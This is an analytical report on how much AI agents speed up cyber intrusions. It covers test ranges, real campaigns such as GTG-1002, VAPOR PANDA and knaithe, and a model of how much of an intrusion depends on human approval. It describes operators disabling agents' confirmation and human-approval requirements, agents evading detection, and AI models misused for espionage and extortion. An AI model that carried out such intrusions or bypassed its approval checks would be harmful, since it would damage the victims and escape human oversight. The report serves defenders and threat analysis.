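The recovery from the refusal is the most informative part because a fixed script would have needed instructions for that exact refusal, and Zealot had none. Another time, the supervisor sent the network specialist back to scan a newly discovered network after the first stolen account turned out to have too few permissions.

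The theft took two to three minutes from initial access to exfiltration, according to daily.dev's *'Zealot' Shows What AI's Capable of in Staged Cloud Attack*. The specialists worked in turn rather than in parallel, so the speed came from short pauses between steps. This is in the same range as the eight minutes Sysdig's intruder took to gain administrator rights in a real cloud account, though Zealot also stole data and was helped by weaknesses planted in the test environment.

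The two to three minutes probably exclude some of Zealot's slowest work, because Unit 42 lists reconnaissance as the stage before initial access, and the network specialist agent often got stuck there. It would exhaustively examine an address that a person could see at once was irrelevant. In several cases, the agents fell into loops that only a person could end. Unit 42 does not say how many times people intervened or how long the interventions took.

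If one run in three needed a person to intervene, Zealot running unattended would have taken far longer than three minutes on average. An operator who was watching could have ended a loop within seconds, but without one the agent would have kept examining the same address overnight.

### Agents and professionals on one live network

Neither AISI nor Unit 42 had people attempt these tests alongside the agents. A Stanford-led team tested both on a live university network, using professional penetration testers and several AI agents, including ARTEMIS, an agentic framework it had developed. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) concludes that ARTEMIS compared favourably with the professionals and cost a fraction as much.

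The study avoids two weaknesses of cyber ranges. It used an existing network with the clutter of a real organisation, rather than one built for the test, and its comparison with humans did not rely on estimates.

It still doesn't provide a time to objective, because the researchers set the time and compared what people and agents had found. The professionals had up to 10 hours of active work, spread over four days of access. AISI instead measures how long it takes to reach a fixed result.

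A higher score in a fixed time suggests greater speed, but it is an uncertain guide to how much faster an agent would complete a targeted intrusion. Suppose a person finds six weaknesses in 10 hours and an agent finds nine in the same time. The agent's rate is 1.5 times as high, but it may have found nine easy weaknesses and missed the one that leads to the valuable data, which might matter more to an intruder seeking that data than all the others.

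The 10-hour limit may also favour the agents. Most professional tests last one or two weeks, and human testers use the first days to learn how an organisation works. An agent that reads quickly has a larger advantage in a shorter test.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have stopped. This helped both sides, but probably gave more help to the one whose activity was easier to detect. There were too few participants for a reliable statistical comparison, so a different group of professionals might have outperformed the AI.

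### Defenders, planted routes and budgets

| Test | Clock starts | Clock stops | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated ransomware attack (Unit 42, 2025) | Initial compromise | Exfiltration | 25 minutes |
| Zealot (Unit 42, as reported by daily.dev) | Initial access | Exfiltration | 2 to 3 minutes |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra (AISI) | Agent begins with access to the network but no credentials | Control of the research section | 15.4 hours (median) |
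| Live university network (Stanford-led study) | Start of active work | Fixed limit | Up to 10 hours for each professional |

The main reason to expect agents to progress more slowly in a real intrusion is that nobody defends the test networks. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy runs automatic protection, but no security team watches it or responds. AISI also had to turn off a Windows feature that helps protect stored credentials, because it worked badly on the simulated machines.

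If a test doesn't penalize noise, an agent can choose the fastest method. Suppose a loud search for passwords at Tarnfield takes one hour and a quiet one takes six. On an unwatched range, the agent uses the loud search and the testers record one hour. In a company that would notice the loud search and disconnect the machine, the agent would need the six-hour search.

Agents seem to be much less reliable at staying hidden than at breaking in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation, reports that the model averaged a 100% success rate on individual network attack tasks but only 52% on evasion. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and 51%, so the newer model hardly improved at evasion. If an intrusion required three independent successes at evasion, each with a 52% chance, only about 14% of attempts would succeed at all three (0.52 × 0.52 × 0.52).

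Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, although it solved AISI's hardened range every time. The two evaluators may have meant different things by "hardened", so AISI's result is weak evidence that an agent would breach a well-defended company in 15 or 40 hours.

Planted weaknesses also save the agent time, because they guarantee that a route exists. Real intruders can spend days on a target that has no usable weakness, and GTG-1002 and VAPOR PANDA failed against most of their targets. Zero Energy is better evidence in this respect, but it is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services or real users. Its agents therefore had less to search but also fewer ways in, since there was no employee who might open a malicious file.

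Other features of the tests make agents look weaker than they are. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more tokens. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens for each of the shorter tasks it uses to estimate time horizons, and uses simple software around the model. It does this to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that the setup understates what the models can do.

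A token limit makes an agent look less capable, but it also makes the agent's successes look faster, because it cuts off the slower attempts. Suppose ten attempts would need 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 40 hours to succeed, and the budget runs out after 12 hours. Only three attempts succeed, with an average time of 8 hours. Without the limit, all ten would succeed, with an average of 22 hours. The Zero Energy medians for the two Astra models aren't affected, because every run that finished was a success.

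Better software around a model can matter as much as a better model. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on a real network, in seven stages from reconnaissance to control of the network's accounts. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos completed all seven. A cheap harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, then closed the gap between Mythos and other models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models on their own materially understates the risk. Booz Allen has since added newer models and revised its rankings.

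AISI likewise expects that a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could have improved the results on Zero Energy. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is the more relevant test for campaigns like GTG-1002. A person could have stopped the models from spending so long on some dead ends, as Unit 42's staff did with Zealot.

The models in these tests may also be better than those that many intruders use. AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not describe the public versions. Investigators have mostly found DeepSeek models on attackers' ARTEX installations. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading models that anyone can download, including DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released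 four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, intruders could first download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027.

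## How much faster, compared with what

AISI timed its agents on Zero Energy, but nobody has timed people attacking the same network. Accounts of real intrusions also lack a measured human time, so investigators sometimes estimate how long people would have needed. The speed-up is the human time divided by the agents' time, and either number can be misleading.

### Nine durations in one table

The table covers the main cases with a published duration. It leaves out GTG-2002, the FortiGate campaign, the Mexican breaches and JadePuffer because no one has published how long a complete intrusion took in any of them. The 11 days given for VAPOR PANDA also cover a whole campaign, but the table includes the case because CrowdStrike compared the agents' pace with people's.

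| Case and who measured it | Clock starts | Clock stops | Duration | Human comparison | Evidence of AI use | Detected | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, breaking in (Anthropic) | First scan of the target | Initial access and first exploration | 1–4 hours, plus 2–10 minutes of review | No time, only an estimate of ten people's work | Strong: the developer's own records | Mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 |
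| GTG-1002, copying a database (Anthropic) | Login with stolen credentials | Exfiltration and a written summary | 2–6 hours, plus 5–20 minutes of review | As above | As above | Mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 |
| AWS account (Brucato and Clark) | Theft of a working key | Administrator rights | 8 minutes | None | Moderate for the code, weak for the decisions | 28 November 2025 | 2026 |
| Mass credential theft (Google) | Start of planning, after the break-in | Theft of thousands of credentials | Under 6 hours | None | Strong: chatbot, prompt and instruction files | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 September 2026 |
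| Extortion of an AWS customer (Sygnia) | Initial access | Broad control of the cloud | About 72 hours | "Several weeks" for one person, a professional judgement | Moderate: scripts, reports and parallel activity | – | July 2026 |
| Company network (Unit 42) | Probably the break-in | Probably the takeover of AI services | Under 10 hours | About two weeks, a professional judgement | Strong for use, weak for who made the decisions | By 26 August 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
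| Storm-0940 with ARTEX (Microsoft) | "Initial targeting" | Privileged access | Under 3 hours in some cases | None | Microsoft identified the framework | 15 October 2026, at ConnectWise | 21 October 2026 |
| VAPOR PANDA with ARTEX (CrowdStrike) | First exploitation seen from the group's controller | End of the observed activity | 11 days, for more than 200 targets | Up to 40 commands an hour by hand | Strong: the agents' transcripts | 17 October 2026 | 29 October 2026 |
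| Educational institution (Kaspersky) | Installation of the agent | Control of administrator accounts | 3–4 days | None | Kaspersky identified the framework | – | 2 November 2026 |

Six of the nine timings start at or after initial access, assuming that the ten-hour timing began with the break-in. These six leave out the choice of victim and the search for a way in, which took Tarnfield's operator nine days. Only two timings end with a theft, those for GTG-1002's database and Google's credential case.

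Only the Sygnia and Unit 42 cases include a time for human attackers, and in both it is an investigator's estimate. Investigators make such estimates after reconstructing the route that worked. A person attacking the same company would not have known that route and might have lost days on others, so the estimate could be too low. It could also be too high if the investigators had an average team in mind but a very good one would otherwise have carried out the attack.

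The table can't show whether agents got faster between September 2025 and November 2026. The eight-minute case is one of the oldest and the 72-hour case came later, but the two times are for different work.

VAPOR PANDA's campaign may also have lasted longer than 11 days, continuing after CrowdStrike stopped collecting evidence for its report. Bot Mutiny says CrowdStrike first saw the exploitation on 17 October, so the 11 days ended on about 27 October, two days before the company published.

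### Two weeks against ten hours

Unit 42 estimates that people would have needed around two weeks for the work in its ten-hour case. Two full weeks contain 336 hours, which gives a speed-up of about 34 times. If only working time counts, two weeks contain ten eight-hour days, or 80 hours, and the speed-up is 8 times.

Only the second figure compares hours worked. The first also counts the people's nights and weekends, which makes it 4.2 times larger (336 / 80). Any attacker that never stopped would gain this factor, even if it worked no faster than a person. The larger figure is still useful to a defender, who would have 14 days to notice a human team but only ten hours to notice the agents.

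Sam Rubin's figure of at least ten days, from the August briefing that CyberScoop covered, may be the same estimate, because two working weeks contain ten working days. If Rubin meant calendar days, ten days would include six to eight working days, and the speed-up in working hours would be about five- or sixfold.

Unit 42 compares the impact with a coordinated effort by "multiple red teams", groups of professionals who simulate attacks. If this meant two teams of four, eight people would each work 80 hours over the two weeks, for a total of 640 hours. The single attacker worked at most ten hours while the agents ran, so the labour saving would be at least 64-fold, although the work would have finished only eight times sooner.

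None of these figures includes the attacker's preparation. If setting up and testing the agents took 40 hours, the attack took 50 hours in total and the speed-up falls to 80 / 50 = 1.6. If the attacker used the same setup on ten victims, preparation would add four hours to each attack and the speed-up would be 80 / 14 = 5.7. Red teams also prepare, so a fair comparison would include their preparation time too.

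The same calculation gives a much smaller speed-up for Sygnia's 72-hour case. If "several weeks" means three, the speed-up is 504 / 72 = 7 in calendar time and 120 / 72 = 1.7 in working hours.

Some of the most impressive ratios can come from mixing active hours with elapsed hours. In one attack that Faisal describes, the agent was active for 140 minutes spread across two days. Suppose a person would have needed one working week for the same job.

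| Human time | Agent's time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar week, 168 hours | Active time, 2.33 hours | 72 |
| Working week, 40 hours | Active time, 2.33 hours | 17 |
| Calendar week, 168 hours | Two full days, 48 hours | 3.5 |

The first row is a mistake because it counts the person's nights but not the agent's pauses. The second row compares time spent working, and the third compares how long the intrusion lasted.

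### Intrusions were already getting shorter

Some of the speed in these cases might have come without agents. Alam Rakamy's *Unit 42 by Palo Alto Networks Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* reproduces the company's figures for the mean time from initial access to exfiltration, which fell from nine days in 2021 to two days in 2024. Unit 42 presents the fall as following the introduction of AI. But in 2024, the state-backed groups that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google observed were mostly using chatbots for research, translation and short scripts, and these uses could hardly have shortened the mean time by a week.

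The mean time fell from nine days to two over three years, or about 39% a year. If that trend had continued for two more years, the mean would have been about 18 hours by 2026 (48 × 0.61 × 0.61). This projection uses only two data points and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even so, an intrusion of just under ten hours would not have been remarkable in 2026 for its length alone, since one in five thefts in 2024 already took less than an hour.

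Changes in how criminal groups work together explain part of the trend. The median hand-off time between groups fell to 22 seconds, largely because the first group now installs the second group's tools in advance. Mandiant also found that 30% of ransomware intrusions in 2025 began with an earlier compromise, up from 15% in 2024.

That shift can lower an average even if nobody works faster. Suppose a ransom attack takes 5 hours when the gang starts with a ready-made foothold and 20 hours when it doesn't. Doubling the share of ready-made footholds from 15% to 30% would cut the average by 13%, from 17.75 hours to 15.5. This effect is too small to account for a fourfold fall.

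Unit 42's next annual report, which covers more than 750 incidents in 50 countries, shows a fall of about that size. Digitalisation World's *Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) reports a drop in exfiltration time from five hours to about 72 minutes and suggests that AI may be contributing. The mean for 2024 in the earlier series was two days, so these figures must describe a different group of cases or a different kind of average.

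Very short times don't require agents either. Gaining administrator rights in a cloud account in eight minutes is fast, but people with prepared scripts can do it. By comparison, the breakout CrowdStrike reported took 27 seconds, and the law-firm theft began after about four minutes.

The trend explains the length of the ten-hour case better than it explains how much the attacker did in that time. A thief can finish within an hour by copying one shared folder, but the ten-hour attacker worked through several very different systems. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* says the methods were not especially novel and the main change was how quickly the agents could carry them out, assess the results and choose the next step.

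Comparing agents with people over the same period is the best way to separate the effect of agents from the trend. Unit 42's median gaps between commands measure only part of an intrusion, but they come from a survey of attacks over only three months, so a gradual change over several years can't explain the difference between people and agents.

The Kaspersky case allows a rough comparison within one network. People spent about a day on reconnaissance, and the agent later spent about five hours mapping machines and accounts. The people took about 4.8 times as long if the day is counted as 24 hours, or 1.6 times as long if they worked eight hours. But the two jobs were not identical, and the operators could have given the agent what they had already learned.

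### How the assessments changed during 2026

A few fast cases don't show how common such intrusions are. Companies that investigate many breaches can judge this better, and what they wrote changed considerably over the year.

Mandiant, drawing on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, concluded that 2025 was not the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. It blamed "fundamental human and systemic failures" for the vast majority of successful intrusions, an explanation that would still fit many of the 2026 cases. For example, the ten-hour attacker's agents found passwords that developers had left in source code. Agents can therefore speed up an intrusion even when human failure made it possible.

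In February 2026, Google was still describing gains in attackers' productivity during the last quarter of 2025. By 11 May, it saw attackers moving to the "industrial-scale application of generative models". It had identified, for the first time, a zero-day exploit that it believed a criminal group had developed with AI. It had also identified a suspected Chinese group that had used agentic tools against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. But attackers still used AI most often for research and troubleshooting, much as ordinary users do.

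Staff at Unit 42 differed over how much had changed. In *AI, Automation and Attacks*, Andy Piazza, Unit 42's senior director of threat intelligence, said that AI-enabled campaigns were "nascent and have not had major impacts" and looked more prominent in the media than they were in practice. Richard Emerson put more weight on the growing sophistication of AI use, citing an extortion operation in which an agent worked from start to finish. Rubin went much further at the August briefing, where Unit 42 warned that AI had now shifted the balance of power from defenders to attackers, CyberScoop reported.

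Counts reported in September were larger. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike had tracked 26 adversaries using agents in 30 days. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that such adversaries ran full intrusions in minutes, but that time can't be compared with those in the table without a defined start and end. Anthropic's misuse report, also published in September, covered 37 of the groups the company tracks. GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of actor Anthropic investigated, but this doesn't show what share of all intrusions used agents.

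Google's September report was more cautious. Google wrote that it had seen no fully autonomous pipelines, but according to CyberInsider, this referred only to pipelines that both discovered and exploited zero-days, which have no patch.

On 16 November, Google reported what it believed was the first attack that AI had run from end to end. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system that compared software before and after a patch to identify the flaw the patch had fixed, then wrote an exploit and launched it. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. The flaws already had patches, so the finding does not contradict that September statement. The attack is also closer to mass exploitation than to a targeted intrusion, and Otto does not say how long any of the break-ins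 took.

Otto also reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI could be one reason for the rise, but a count of exploited flaws doesn't show who or what found them. Counts of AI-written exploits are an even weaker guide. After the makers of the web language PHP patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, most of which didn't work.

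Dekel and Fakterman's survey, published on 24 November, is the year's most useful assessment for judging how typical the fast cases are, because it compares more than ten campaigns. They date from July to September and targeted sectors including government, logistics, manufacturing and education. The agents used standard tools, and in every campaign an attacker had first planted a web shell through a vulnerable web application, as Faisal notes.

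If Unit 42 still handles about 750 incidents a year, or roughly 190 every three months, ten campaigns would be about 5% of its normal workload. The true share could be higher or lower, since one campaign can hit many organisations and some victims may never have hired Unit 42. CrowdStrike counted about 45 agent attacks in September and 126 in October, so any estimate based on July to September was probably too low by October.

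Unit 42 published further cases that autumn. *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026) describes a campaign that involved custom malware and credential theft. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) covers intrusions that used Cairn, another open-source framework. The change in the assessments therefore reflects an increase in known cases, not just stronger wording, although some of the increase is probably due to better recognition of agents.

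### What each publisher can see and sell

An AI developer sees only what intruders do with its own models. If intruders move to downloadable models, Anthropic may record fewer of them even as their number grows. Google has a wider view because its reports combine Mandiant's investigations with its tracking of attackers and the activity it detects on its own platforms, as SecurityBrief Asia explains.

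Security companies see more of the victims' side, but they earn money from defending against the threat they describe. The day Google published its November assessment, it also published Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes a product that uses Gemini against automated attacks. *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (Alspach, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike's chief executive discussed the threat from autonomous agents while arguing for frontier AI in defence, which the company was preparing to offer. CrowdStrike announced an expansion of its threat-hunting service the day after it published the VAPOR PANDA findings.

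This interest is more likely to affect which number a company puts in the headline than whether the number is true. CrowdStrike's four-minute figure for the law-firm theft, for example, was accurate but covered only the time before copying began. In the ten-hour case, both Unit 42 and the attacker had a reason to stress the agents' power, so their agreement about the role of AI is weaker evidence than the traces Unit 42 found on the victim's systems.

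The same companies sometimes publish findings that make the threat look smaller. Two days after the PHP patches, CrowdStrike argued that technical obstacles would probably prevent immediate widespread exploitation. Piazza's remark about media coverage also didn't help sell Unit 42's services. Such statements deserve extra weight because they go against the publisher's interest.

Noisy attackers are more likely to be detected. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* describes an agent that accidentally started a file server in its own home directory, which let Unit 42 read the configuration files and instructions behind a campaign against more than 400 targets. Careless exposure also let investigators see the operations of VAPOR PANDA, the FortiGate operator and the intruder in Mexico. Careless operators may be more willing than careful ones to let agents run at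 full speed.

Known cases could overstate the share of intrusions that are fast if defenders catch loud, fast ones more often than quiet, slow ones. Suppose agents carry out 100 intrusions, of which 50 are loud and take three hours each and 50 are quiet and take ten days each. If defenders catch 60% of the loud ones and 10% of the quiet ones, they find 30 fast intrusions and 5 slow ones. About 86% of the known cases would then be fast, compared with 50% of all the intrusions.

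Investigators' capacity may also affect the sample. EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) relays an NBC News report that some organisations sought emergency help after a breach and could not get it, so their cases may never enter any statistics. It is hard to tell which way this biases the durations, because responders might prioritise the fastest attacks or their existing customers.

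Failed and slow attacks are also less likely to be published. A security company has little reason to write up an agent that spent three weeks on a network and got nowhere, and the victim may not know that it happened. When such attempts do appear, they are usually background to a success, as Storm-0940's failures were. Failures can't be averaged into the published times, because an attack that never reaches its objective has no time to objective. Publishing the number of attempts and the agent hours spent on them would show how much work lay behind each fast success.

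## Where human operators still set the pace

How much an agent shortens an intrusion depends on how much of the intrusion is work an agent can do. A simple model divides the total time T into agent work (A), human review (R) and waiting for people or outside events (W):

T = A + R + W

Agent work includes the time the agents' tools take to run. Review is the time an operator spends reading findings and deciding what to do about them. Waiting is the time when the intrusion is stalled, for example because the operator is asleep or an administrator whose password the intruder wants hasn't logged in.

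Faster agents shorten only the first term. If they become s times as fast, the total falls to A / s + R + W, which is never less than R + W. This is a case of Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about running programs on several processors. In words, speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part takes. If agent work makes up a share p of the original time, the formula is:

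overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

The speedup of the whole intrusion stays below 1 / (1 − p), however large s becomes. If agent work takes up 80% of an intrusion's time, agents that worked instantly would make the whole intrusion only 1 / 0.2 = 5 times as fast. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers gave Kapko command rates of up to 40 an hour by hand and more than 1,500 with ARTEX. Those rates apply at most to that 80%, and speeding it up 1,500 / 40 = 37.5 times would make the whole intrusion about 4.5 times as fast.

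The three parts can overlap, so the formula is an approximation. In the CyberStrikeAI intrusion at an internet provider, the intruder collected data, spread to other servers and set up an internal relay at the same time (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026). In a case like this, A is the time from the start of the agents' work to its end, not the sum of the times for each task. Agents can also continue one task while another waits for approval, so W should include only the waits that stop all work.

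### One absence at an approval point

Anthropic's two timed examples from GTG-1002 add up to 3 to 10 hours of agent work and 7 to 30 minutes of review. They don't cover a complete intrusion, but they are the best published figures for comparing agent time (A) with review time (R).

| Case | Total time | With agents ten times as fast | With instant agents | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
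| Shorter, operator present | 3 h 7 min | 25 min | 7 min | 27 |
| Shorter, one eight-hour absence | 11 h 7 min | 8 h 25 min | 8 h 7 min | 1.4 |
| Longer, operator present | 10 h 30 min | 1 h 30 min | 30 min | 21 |
| Longer, one eight-hour absence | 18 h 30 min | 9 h 30 min | 8 h 30 min | 2.2 |

If the operator is present throughout, an intrusion that starts at 09:00 ends just after noon in the shorter case and at 19:30 in the longer one. A single eight-hour absence at an approval point makes the shorter case 3.6 times as long and the longer one 1.8 times as long, and removes most of the benefit of faster agents.

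An operator might save more time by changing the schedule than by changing the model. The GTG-1002 operators mostly worked from 09:00 to 18:00, so an agent that reached an approval point at 19:00 would have waited 14 hours for an answer. Starting the run three hours earlier or adding a night shift would have avoided the wait.

Attacking more targets at once can lengthen the waits. If each of GTG-1002's roughly 30 targets had needed 7 to 30 minutes of review, one operator would have taken 3.5 to 15 hours to review them all. Even if the operator had worked without a break, the last agents in the queue would have had to wait while the operator reviewed the other agents' findings.

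### Seven tasks for people

Some human tasks hold up the intrusion itself, and others delay only what the intruder does with the result.

| Task | Cases that show it | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | GTG-1002, VAPOR PANDA | The start, before most clocks begin |
| Permitting exploitation | GTG-1002 | The intrusion |
| Checking false findings | GTG-1002 | The intrusion |
| Deciding what to take | GTG-1002 | The theft, unless the data has already left |
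| Using the intelligence | BRICKSTORM, GTG-1002 | Only what follows |
| Negotiating a ransom | GTG-2002, the ten-hour case | Only the payment |
| Handing access to another team | GTG-1002 | Only what follows, if the theft is over |

**Choosing targets.** An operator can prepare a list of targets in advance, as VAPOR PANDA's did, so the choice causes no delay once the agents are running. An operator can also leave the choice to an agent. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* stresses that a Chinese-speaking operator with the alias knaithe did this in the DeepSeek campaign that Unit 42 reported in July 2026. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking*, a security vendor's summary of the case, describes one full cycle. The agent's first attack failed because the target's configuration didn't match, so it looked for more valuable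 targets, settled on a different kind of software and tried again. Leaving the choice to an agent suits an intruder who will accept any victim, but an operator who wants Tarnfield's pump design has already chosen the target.

GTG-1002's agents needed permission before they could use an exploit to get in, so any delay in the operator's reply delayed the intrusion. In the ten-hour ransom case, Unit 42's diagram shows the attacker making the "consequential decisions", but Unit 42 doesn't say whether the agents stopped to wait for them.

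A ransom attack on British schools in September 2026 suggests how decisions like these may look in a victim's records. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes how a criminal working with the 3AM ransomware broke into one school and reached others from there. When a command failed, the attacker tried again 40 to 101 seconds later, whether changing a detail or rewriting the whole command. Moving on to a new task took minutes, and before one series of retries the commands came two to sixteen minutes apart. Baciu thinks the timing fits a person choosing each new step and a model handling the retries.

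Baciu counted nine retries at these intervals. Together they would take between 6 and 15 minutes, so one long pause for a decision could last as long as all nine. The evidence for which steps a person took and which the model took is indirect, however, because Bitdefender, Baciu's company, had no access to the attacker's machine. It could not rule out that a person was copying commands and results between a chatbot and the victim's network. A model might also need longer to plan a new task than to correct an old one.

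**Checking false findings.** The operator has to spend time checking a false finding, and if the operator misses it, the agents lose time too. Anthropic found that GTG-1002's operators had to validate everything Claude reported. A more accurate AI model would therefore reduce R as well as A, an exception to the simple version of the model.

**Deciding what to take.** GTG-1002's operators approved the final exfiltration after the agents had sorted the data. But in Anthropic's list of steps, the agents download the complete results to a "local system" before they sort them and before the operator gives approval. If that system belonged to the group, the data had already left the victim's network, and the approval delayed only the choice of what to keep. An intruder in a hurry can deliberately copy everything and choose later, though somebody may notice the larger transfer.

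**Using the intelligence.** Someone has to read what the agents have stolen and decide what it means. This doesn't delay the theft, but it can affect later intrusions. VAPOR PANDA's agent got into the Greek government body's mail faster because someone had made use of old stolen data, in this case keys from a 2022 file.

**Negotiating a ransom.** Unit 42 took part in the negotiations in the ten-hour case but doesn't say how long they lasted. GTG-2002 gave victims 48 to 72 hours to pay in its ransom notes. If a victim paid at that deadline after a ten-hour intrusion, the criminal would have the money 58 to 82 hours after the intrusion began. Halving the intrusion time would shorten that total by only 6% to 9%. Negotiations may take longer when the stolen material is hard to value. SiliconANGLE reports that extortionists stole drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation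 and threatened to publish both.

Anthropic found evidence that GTG-1002 handed its access to another team after collecting the intelligence it wanted, so the handover delayed only the long-term spying that followed. A handover before the theft delays the intrusion itself, which cannot continue until the second team takes over. Criminal groups have largely removed that delay without help from AI.

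### Limits of ability and choices

People take part in these intrusions because agents make mistakes or get stuck and need help. Operators may also want to keep control even when the agents could continue. Better models remove only the delays caused by the agents' failures.

A single approval point can let operators both give permission and check for errors. GTG-1002 operators gave permission when they told Claude to continue, and checked for errors when they asked whether it was sure. If Claude had been perfectly accurate, they would not have needed to ask, but the group might still have wanted to give permission.

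The agent in the knaithe campaign was limited by its abilities. According to Deepwatch, its attacks stalled at systems that required a login. The operator then stole data and planted a backdoor by hand, but on other systems, so this doesn't show that a person could have got past the barriers that stopped the agent.

In tests, limits like this have sometimes disappeared within one generation of models, as happened on AISI's Zero Energy range. Evidence from real intrusions is harder to interpret. At the internet provider, the intruder kept changing accounts, tools and routes when an attempt failed. If agents did this alone, they were much better at adapting than the FortiGate operator's setup had been in early 2026. But Microsoft, quoted by The Hacker News, says its evidence doesn't show how the operator and the AI divided the work.

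Operators may choose to slow down for fear of exposure, as the patience of the BRICKSTORM spies suggests, or because of political risk. If investigators trace a break-in at a foreign ministry to an intelligence service, the consequences can include expelled diplomats or sanctions, so a government may prefer to decide slowly rather than risk a mistake. The person at the keyboard may also lack the authority to approve an attack on a sensitive target. If only a senior official can approve it, and that official is travelling until Thursday, even highly capable agents have to wait until then.

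No published case describes operators waiting for a superior's permission. Outsiders would have trouble recognising such a wait, since the victim's logs would show only a gap in activity. In the Kaspersky case, Zorz reports two quiet weeks between the manual break-in and the installation of the agent. The operators could have been waiting for permission, setting up their framework or attacking someone else.

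Better models may still change some of these choices indirectly. An operator who has seen an agent complete 50 intrusions without an alarm has less reason to check the next one. There is little sign of such reliability so far, since GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at evasion than its predecessor in Irregular's tests. Operators may therefore keep supervising agents to avoid detection after they have stopped supervising them to correct technical errors.

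### Whether approval points will last

Some operators already let AI agents act without human approval. The GTG-2002 extortionist turned off Claude Code's confirmation requests in 2025, and Deepwatch reports that knaithe also disabled the human approval requirement. According to SiliconANGLE, Google's threat intelligence group wrote in September 2026 that the biggest change since its May report was how little human involvement remained. Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, expects criminals to move towards attacks that are "faster than we can respond to". Two months later, Google reported the first attack it believed AI had run from end to end.

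Others think the operator will remain important. Trent calls the operator in the VAPOR PANDA campaign "still essential", citing the deliberate steering and knowledge of the field evident in the transcripts. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report found that people still set the targets and reviewed the exfiltration in the operations Anthropic had disrupted. Claude's false findings are a weaker argument for keeping operators, because they justify only the approval points meant to catch errors.

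Part of the disagreement comes from counting different things as approval. A coding tool may ask for confirmation before every command, and an operator who turns this off can still decide each morning which network to enter, roughly as GTG-2002's operator did. Turning off the requests removes hundreds of short interruptions, but the agent may still have to wait for the larger decisions.

The results of the knaithe campaign are also evidence against removing people too early. They aren't conclusive, since this was only one campaign and stronger models might have done better than DeepSeek, which the operator relied on. But the campaign does show that an operator can turn off approvals long before the agents are good enough to work well without them.

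Whether an intruder benefits from removing approval points depends on its goal. Suppose an operator who reviews every stage can supervise 20 intrusions a week, half of which succeed, while unattended agents attempt 100 and succeed in 15%. A gang that will take any victim would benefit from removing the approval points, because it would get 15 victims a week instead of 10. For a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry, removing them would cut the chance of success from 50% to 15%, and a failed attempt might alert the ministry. On this reasoning, approval points should disappear first from mass extortion and last from espionage against a few sensitive targets.

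Espionage groups could also keep control without making the agents wait. The Hacker News reports that VAPOR PANDA ran several intrusions at once, with the operator stepping in only to steer them. If agents continue by default and the operator can interrupt, an eight-hour absence adds nothing to W. The drawback is that the operator can only limit the damage from a mistake after it happens. VAPOR PANDA is a state-backed group with sensitive targets, so its apparent willingness to work this way is evidence that spies won't always make agents wait for permission.

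### Delays from the other side

Defenders, AI developers and ordinary employees also affect how long an intrusion takes, often without knowing that one is under way.

Access controls cause a long delay only if the intruder has no other route. The blocked Terraform change in the ten-hour case probably caused little delay because the intruder had another route. At the internet provider, the network blocked direct connections to the intruder's server, but within minutes the intruder had found a neighbouring machine with different access and used it as a relay. Login requirements were a greater obstacle in the knaithe campaign, where the unattended attack stalled even though the agent tried one kind of software after another.

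Defenders can also try to slow each step. Deepwatch recommends limiting how many requests a system accepts, and using decoys that lead an agent to spend time attacking software that doesn't exist. An agent that needs 3,000 requests and can send 1,500 an hour finishes in two hours. If the system accepts only one every ten seconds, the same work takes 8 hours and 20 minutes. An agent that spreads its requests over many addresses may avoid part of this delay. Deepwatch sells defence services and gives no measurements of how well these methods work against agents.

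AI developers can interrupt an intrusion by banning the accounts behind it. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts over ten days as it found them, so the group may have kept some access until the end of that period. A ban delays the intruder for as long as it takes to open another account or switch to another model. An intruder who has kept good records can switch more easily. Developers can't ban anyone from a model that runs on the intruder's own machines.

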